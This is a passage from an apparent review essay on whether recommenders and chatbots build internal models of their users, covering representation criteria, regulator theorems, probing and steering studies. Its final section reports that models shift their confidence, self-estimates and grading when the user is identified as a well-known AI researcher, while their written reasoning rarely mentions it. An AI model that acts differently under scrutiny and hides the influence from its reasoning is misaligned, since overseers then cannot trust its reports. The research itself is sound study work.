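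| It drives behaviour | Swap in another person's state and see whether the output changes to match, in several tasks | The phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer |
| It can be wrong about the person | Mislead the system with untypical cues, then correct the state and see whether the output improves | A photograph |

Yetman objects that Harding's definition explains too little because it concerns one task at a time. A model should help with several tasks, just as a map of Toronto should help someone travel between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. A state that only switches a program's spelling from "color" to "colour" is therefore hardly a model of the user's nationality, even if it tracks nationality well.

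The last criterion is the most disputed. Smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature. If carrying information were enough for representation, language models would face no special barrier to representing the world, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out. But on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which leaves no room for error. A photograph of a 45-year-old who looks 30 isn't mistaken about his age, but a system that treats him as 30 is.

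When a probe's guess is wrong, the error may be in the probe rather than the network. Harding therefore proposes correcting the network's internal state and checking whether the output changes. In Harding's example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If researchers change only that part of the state, so that it represents a noun, and BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the explanation was probably right. Researchers could run the same test on a chatbot that seems to have misclassified an adult as a child.

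Yetman rejects the possibility of error as a criterion for representation in general, because accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. A driver who never leaves the highways can rely on a map that shows only the highways correctly, while someone who consistently reads a perfect map upside down will get lost. This is a good objection to the general criterion, but the possibility of error is still useful for user models because it helps distinguish a conclusion about the person from the evidence for it.

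Researchers have run more than one or two of these tests on only a few of the systems in earlier sections. A recommender's user vector passes fairly well as a model of taste, because it combines a person's ratings, determines the recommendations, and can be wrong about someone whose children borrow the account. Researchers can often infer gender from the vector with a probe, but this doesn't show that the vector is a model of the person's gender. To show that, they would have to change what the vector implies about gender without changing what it implies about taste, and find that the recommendations changed.

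### Does competence require a model?

Such tests would be unnecessary if no system could do well without modelling whatever it deals with, since any system that served its users well would then have to model them. The classic version of this argument is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator chooses an action, which determines an outcome together with the state of the regulated system. An optimal regulator makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states, and they count such a regulator as a model of the system.

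To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways. If the two responses led to different outcomes, using the one with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes vary less. But an optimal regulator already minimizes that variation, so both responses must lead to the same outcome, and one of them is unnecessary. Removing the unnecessary responses leaves exactly one response to each state.

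The result is much weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call those unnecessarily complex. The regulator's action can also be a constant function of the state. If one action gives the same outcome in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always takes that action and needs no information about the state. A program that corrects spreadsheet formulas is a partial example. The right correction is the same whether the user is 20 or 70, so the simplest optimal program uses the formula but not the user's age.

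Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. They count a regulator as good if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can always interpret such a regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently as new inputs arrive. But the beliefs may be trivial. For instance, a regulator with one internal state can only have a belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer attributes the beliefs, and that another observer might attribute different ones. The theorem therefore can't show that a network has any particular belief about its user.

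A more substantial result comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that can see the full state of its environment and pursues goals made up of as many as n successive subgoals. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By examining which actions the agent chooses for different goals, one can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

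√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is one half and the agent is perfect at goals with up to 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. The method offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as getting a door to open at most 30 times in 100 attempts or getting it to open more than 30 times. The agent's choice shows which is more likely, and varying the number 30 narrows down the probability that the door opens. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

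The same paper shows why the result doesn't extend to narrow tasks. An agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its behaviour reveals nothing about these probabilities. A face classifier or speech recogniser is even less like the agents in the theorem, since it gives one answer and pursues no further goal.

The theorem also requires competence at goals that depend on the part of the world in question. If a user's age never affects whether the program can repair a formula, even perfect repairs don't imply that the program models age. The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, but users' traits are mostly hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to less general agents. This removes the obstacle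 of hidden traits, but the result still implies nothing about traits that don't affect the task.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that one could calculate a model of the environment from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show the agent uses such a model, for example to plan. Researchers would still have to look for an internal state that meets the criteria for a user model.

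The argument is strongest for a system such as a tutor that guides many different pupils through long courses. Its success depends on how each pupil responds to explanations and exercises, so a very good tutor's behaviour would have to reflect those responses. The tutor would therefore need to know how pupils learn, but this might include their age or mood only where these affected the teaching.

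## Whether chat assistants form models of their users

Unlike a tutor, a chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so many kinds of facts about its user could improve its answers. Developers typically train a chatbot in two stages, and both reward it for picking up such facts.

In the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. Knowing what kind of author wrote the text helps, as Andreas showed with the toy encyclopedia. Grammar can make the author's gender useful, too. In Portuguese, a woman says thank you with "obrigada" and a man with "obrigado". Suppose half of all authors are women and the network has to predict which of the two words comes next. With no information about the author, its average loss is 1 bit. If the earlier text makes the author's gender 90 per cent certain, the loss falls to 0.47 bits. Training therefore rewards the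 network for inferring gender, even though nobody labelled it.

In the second stage, developers train the network to produce answers that people rate highly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, argue that this training naturally leads chatbots to tailor their answers to the user. In their public talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) described a conversation in Portuguese in which ChatGPT used a masculine form for the user until the user mentioned wearing a dress, and then used a feminine one.

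Finding gender inside a chatbot is therefore less surprising than finding race inside a network that sorts faces by gender. It is harder to show that the chatbot combines cues into a representation of the user that shapes its answers. *Language Models Model Us* reports that gpt-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, could accurately infer demographic facts about essay writers from the text alone. But a model that can infer such facts does not necessarily do so while working on another task.

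Unlike a recommender, a chatbot also has no separate list of numbers for each user. Researchers who assess authors with language models mostly use the models' hidden states, but they take these from widely differing parts of the model, as Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*. Soni and colleagues see a need for models that provide a hidden state for each user.

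### Role-played users

Chen and colleagues looked for a user model in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. To get conversations with known user attributes, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with an assigned age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They then trained two sets of linear probes on the chatbot's hidden states. The reading probes use the state after an added prompt about the user. The control probes, whose directions they also used to steer the chatbot, use the state at the end of the user's message.

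Garg compared the probes for all four attributes with a classifier based on counts of words, word pairs and letter sequences. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. For the last column, Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's.

| Attribute | Guessing | Reading probe | Control probe | Word patterns | Word patterns, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
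| Age | 25 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 88 |
| Gender | 50 | 94 | 91 | 92 | 76 |
| Education | 33 | 96 | 93 | 97 | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 97 | 95 | 96 | 90 |

The reading probes do no better than the word patterns, within the margin of error, and the control probes do slightly worse. The classifier is just as accurate when given only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the role-playing models wrote. Unsurprisingly, they were instructed to write as a person of a certain age or status. The drop in the last column shows that some of the cues are specific to how GPT-3.5 portrays each group.

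Garg concludes that the published accuracies do not settle whether the chatbot has a user model, and that a proper test needs conversations in which the wording does not reveal the attribute. Taken literally, such a test is impossible, because the chatbot has only the wording to infer the attribute from. Researchers need cues that a classifier can't learn from a few thousand labelled conversations but that a model with broad knowledge could interpret. Testing the probes across sources would also help. If probes trained on GPT-3.5's conversations lost less accuracy on Llama-2-Chat's than the word patterns did, they would be detecting something more general than one model's stereotypes.

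Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the study with Chen, had already raised a version of this objection. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it might be responding only to the car's name. They therefore compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with a sentence in which George says that his friend has one, and repeated this for brands from Kia upwards. They concluded that the probe captures the user's status and not just the words.

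This test is more informative than the accuracies. A classifier that adds scores for words and pairs of words would give Rolls-Royce the same advantage over Kia in both sentences, because the words on either side of the brand are the same. If the predicted status rises with the car's price only when the user owns it, the network must have combined the brand with who owns the car.

The word patterns also can't explain the steering results. In one example from the talk, a user in Boston asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. Normally the chatbot suggested direct or connecting flights. When the researchers steered its internal state towards low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights. The two answers can't both be right, so steering changed the factual content of the answer as well as the tone. But strong steering may produce internal states that never occur in ordinary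 conversations, so the example doesn't show that poorer users normally get worse information.

### Conversations with real people

Chatbots reveal much less about users in conversations that real people wrote. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of conversations whose participants had described themselves in surveys. PRISM has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States.

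They gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and asked it to choose each user's attributes from a list. The scores below are equivalent to percentages of correct answers.

| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 58.9 | 70.4 |
| Gender | 49.8 | 58.6 |
| Marital status | 59.3 | 58.3 |
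| Religion | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Age | 52.8 | 50.5 |
| Ethnicity | 73.2 | 68.4 |
| Education | 59.7 | 33.0 |

Kimi beat the majority baseline for only two of the seven attributes, and it gave common answers such as "male" and "native speaker" too often.

A model may represent more about its users than it states when asked, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained linear probes on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and tested the probes on new participants. The probes generally did slightly better than guessing in some of the later layers. Their best scores for distinguishing between two equally common groups were about 70 out of 100, where guessing would score 50. Chen and colleagues' probes scored at least 91 on a similar task, distinguishing men from women.

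Part of the gap may come from the data. About three in five of the PRISM conversations followed an instruction to discuss something controversial or related to the participant's values, and three-quarters of the Community Alignment conversations began with a ready-made question. Someone who asks a ready-made question about cafes in Pondicherry may not reveal their age. To find out how much the models missed, researchers would need to know how much the best possible reader could infer from the same conversations.

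Neplenbroek and colleagues also examined whether users' attributes affect the advice they get. They describe a 2025 study by Kearney and colleagues, who placed questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics after real conversations. Even when the conversations contained no explicit demographic information, models recommended lower salaries to non-white users and gave older users more conservative answers to political questions.

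Neplenbroek's team largely repeated this experiment with three models and found small differences between groups. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations for individual conversations differed by up to $20,000.

The topic of conversation mattered more than the user's group. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two PRISM users.

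| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about finding a job. Changing the topic adds more than $170 to the recommended salary, while changing the user's group adds $14 at most. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they get slightly lower recommendations on average, and this effect doesn't require Llama to infer anyone's age.

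But topics account for only part of the group differences. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical models, the influence of the demographic features typically fell by about 14 per cent. The topics in PRISM are broad, with 22 clusters covering 70 per cent of the conversations, so finer categories might explain more.

The effect of luxury travel could also come from a user model that represents income or wealth, which neither collection includes in its list of attributes. A model that recommends a higher salary after a conversation about luxury hotels may have inferred that the user is rich, or it may be reacting to expensive things in the text. A version of the Rolls-Royce test could separate these explanations, for example by having the user plan the same trip for a client.

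### Writing style and names

A person's writing style can also affect a chatbot's answers without revealing who the person is. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once with features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we", and once without them. Four chatbots mostly gave plainer answers to the versions with these features, and the answers were also less formal.

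In another experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to sign the document with either a name common among women or one common among men. The name had no significant effect on the complexity or style of the answers, but the effects of writing style remained.

They then trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model with 28 layers. A probe could tell the two writing styles apart with 98.8 per cent accuracy at layer 5, and accuracy stayed above 96 per cent from layer 1 to the last layer. Probes for the gender of the name were much less accurate, peaking at 71.7 per cent, also at layer 5.

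Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. Their results seem to me to count against the simplest version of this idea, that style changes the model's estimate of the user's gender and that estimate changes the answer. If that were so, names should have affected the answers too, since a name is usually much better evidence of gender than a "maybe". The person who signs a job application or resignation letter may not be the person typing, but usually is. The models are more likely responding to the style directly.

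The probe scores are also weak evidence about gender, because GPT-4 had inserted or removed particular words, and a simple word classifier could probably distinguish the two styles almost as well. The names may have scored lower because the probes averaged the representations of all tokens. A name is only one or two tokens, while the style markers are spread throughout the request. At layer 0, which represents the tokens before any processing, the probes did no better than guessing. This is hard to explain, because the words themselves differed.

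### Inferring beliefs from answers

Most of these studies compare a model's hidden states with facts about the user. But a chatbot may be wrong about its user, in which case a probe meant to detect its beliefs is trained on the wrong labels. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce instead look for what the chatbot assumes about the user in its answers, which they call a revealed belief. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

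They set two requirements for a claimed user model. It must agree with the chatbot's later answers, which they call consistency, and changing it must change those answers to match, which they call control.

They extract revealed beliefs with a method introduced in *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) for answering questions about a model's internal state in ordinary language. A second language model, the decoder, starts as a copy of the chatbot. It receives the chatbot's hidden states and a question, such as what the chatbot believes the user's nationality is.

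Choi and colleagues trained the decoder on artificial examples. In each, hidden instructions gave the chatbot an attribute of the user, such as how often they exercise, and the user then asked a question whose answer depended on it, such as how many calories to eat. They kept only examples in which the chatbot's answer reflected the attribute, and gave the decoder only the hidden states from the user's question.

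On real PRISM conversations, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B matched the user's stated gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for asking the chatbot directly. The decoder matched the chatbot's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder matched the user's stated gender only 47 per cent of the time. Asking that model directly produced a match 26 per cent of the time or less, perhaps because it is more likely to decline to guess someone's gender.

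The 73 per cent figure is the most interesting because it suggests that the decoder picks up the chatbot's mistakes as well as the facts. A user model should be capable of such mistakes. But the decoder started as a copy of the chatbot, so it might make the same mistakes from the same cues. If a man asks about knitting patterns and the hidden states record only the topic, the chatbot and the decoder might both guess that he is a woman, even though the hidden states contained neither guess.

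Changing a chatbot's hidden states gives better evidence that it uses information about its user than decoding them does. Choi and colleagues adjusted the hidden states until the decoder gave a different answer, for example "male" instead of "female", and then checked what the chatbot wrote. Its answers shifted towards the new attribute, but only a decoder connected to all the layers could steer it reliably. A decoder that read a single middle layer was often good enough for extracting user attributes, which is a further reason not to assume that the chatbot uses information just because a decoder can read it.

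### Writing a belief back into the model

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one small representation for both reading and steering. They chose 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and trust in AI.

1. Show the chatbot a conversation, ask multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probabilities b that it gives to the possible answers. Vary the wording and the order of the options, and average the results.
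2. Give the conversation without the questions to a copy of the chatbot called the teacher. Take its hidden state h at the last token and compress it to v = A·h, a list of 128 numbers instead of 4,096.
3. Give another copy, called the student, one of the questions but not the conversation. Add B·v to the student's hidden state at the same layer, and record its answer probabilities b̂.
4. Adjust A and B to bring b̂ closer to b, leaving the chatbot's own weights unchanged.

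The quantity to minimise is the average, over conversations and attributes, of

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b · log₂(b/b̂)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the chatbot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the user being a woman and the student assigns 0.5 to each of the two answers, D is about 0.28 bits. The student is not given the conversation, so any information it has about the user must come through the 128 numbers.

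To steer the chatbot from "male" to "female", Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average v for "male" from the average v for "female" and added the result to the hidden state through B. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78 per cent of answers to questions about the target attribute. Steering with the difference between average raw hidden states changed 21 per cent, and a random direction of the same size changed 13 per cent. In two other models, the method outperformed raw steering by a smaller margin, 23 and 13 percentage points.

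The comparison favours their method, because they trained B specifically to change answers to these questions, while raw steering had no such training. The result shows that 128 numbers are enough to control what the chatbot answers about its user, but not that the chatbot ordinarily represents the user in those numbers.

Steering one attribute also changed the answers about the other 12, on average 37 per cent of the time. Some spread is reasonable, since a change in someone's education should affect a guess about their income. But 37 per cent is a lot for an intervention meant to change one belief, and the steering falls well short of Harding's standard that other properties should stay roughly the same.

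Steering changed the multiple-choice answers and, in examples of free writing, the protagonist of a story and the film the chatbot recommended. Holmov and colleagues also found that the user's inferred intent affects whether a model refuses a request, even when the wording stays the same. This is evidence that the inferred state influences behaviour, though intent is a special case. A harmful request is itself evidence of bad intent, so a judgement about the person is hard to separate from a judgement about the request.

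The same study gives another reason to be cautious about artificial conversations. The researchers put explicit statements about the user in front of ordinary requests and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the correct answer was the chatbot's own inference about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on explicit statements. The first set of probes had probably learned to recognise particular statements, which natural conversations rarely contain.

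The lists of 128 numbers for different conversations all point in nearly the same direction, and only about a fifth of their content varies from user to user. Decoding the average list gives a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. If decoding one conversation's list also gives a middle-income European man, that result may reflect the default rather than anything in the conversation.

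### Whether the question creates the belief

A chatbot might estimate its user's income only because a researcher asked about it. Similarly, most people can work out how many windows their home has when asked, by imagining each room, though they did not have the number in mind beforehand.

Choi and colleagues ran into this problem with real conversations. When they asked Llama for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the user had written. After trying various requests, they found two that worked for gender in the smaller model, an imaginary Wikipedia summary of the user's life and an imaginary obituary. They found none that worked for other attributes or for the larger model. They also kept only the conversations for which the two requests gave the same answer, so the 73 per cent agreement comes from the chatbot's most consistent cases.

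If a chatbot had a stable estimate of its user's gender, a story and an obituary should usually reflect the same one. The results look more like a weak leaning that the wording of the request can easily override. The inconsistency did not arise when the hidden instructions stated the attribute plainly, so a chatbot may have a stable estimate when the evidence is strong but not when it is weak.

Holmov and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the beliefs they measure may depend on how they ask. Varying the questions and the order of the answers removes some biases, but every version is still a question about the user. An advantage of their method is that the 128 numbers come from the conversation before any question is asked, so the question can't have put the information there. But the numbers might contain cues instead of a conclusion, and the student could draw the conclusion after it receives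 the question.

Chen and colleagues' control probes use the hidden state before anyone asks about the user. They were only two or three percentage points less accurate than the reading probes, so asking added little information that a probe could detect. In those role-played conversations, however, the user's words alone were enough to reveal the attribute being predicted.

Another approach avoids asking the model about the user. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, have a language model write the user's next message after an ordinary question and answer. They designed this to test whether the model represents what is likely to follow its answer, which standard benchmarks don't measure. A similar test could compare the messages a model writes for users of different ages or backgrounds, but it would still require the model to imitate the user, which it may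 not do while answering.

### When the chatbot recognises its user

Tasks unrelated to the user provide a stricter test. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined Claude Code, a programming assistant that includes the user's account email address in the text it gives the model. They gave the model the same tasks under 280 identities, each with an email address, a name and a short professional background, without inventing any conversation about the user.

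The identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. In one task, the model chose what to do in a dilemma and then rated its confidence that it would actually act that way. In others, it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, or responded to a borderline request.

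With well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence in its choices was 1.4 percentage points lower on average than with ordinary users. Its estimate of its chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades out of ten were 0.11 points lower. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence in its choices fell by 5 points. That is nearly eight standard deviations below the average for ordinary users, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

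The invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, which suggests that both the employer and the individual matter. The effect also extends beyond Claude. Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, and 22 were less confident when the user was identified as Askell than with ordinary users, with a statistically significant difference for 16 of them.

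These results are better evidence than the probing studies that information about the user affects several tasks that don't call for it, which is one requirement for a user model. They are weaker evidence that models infer facts about users, because the researchers told the models who the user was, and the models only had to connect the name with what they had learned in training. The names of AI researchers and their employers might also affect a model simply by appearing in the text, as a mention of luxury hotels might affect a salary recommendation. Researchers could test this by having the user mention the same person as a colleague instead.

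A separate model checked 14,066 trials with Claude and found that the written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84 per cent of them, though only summaries of the reasoning were available for Claude Sonnet. In the comparison across model families, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64 per cent of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent, but their answers still changed with the user. Someone who reads only a model's reasoning would therefore miss most of the influence of the user's identity.
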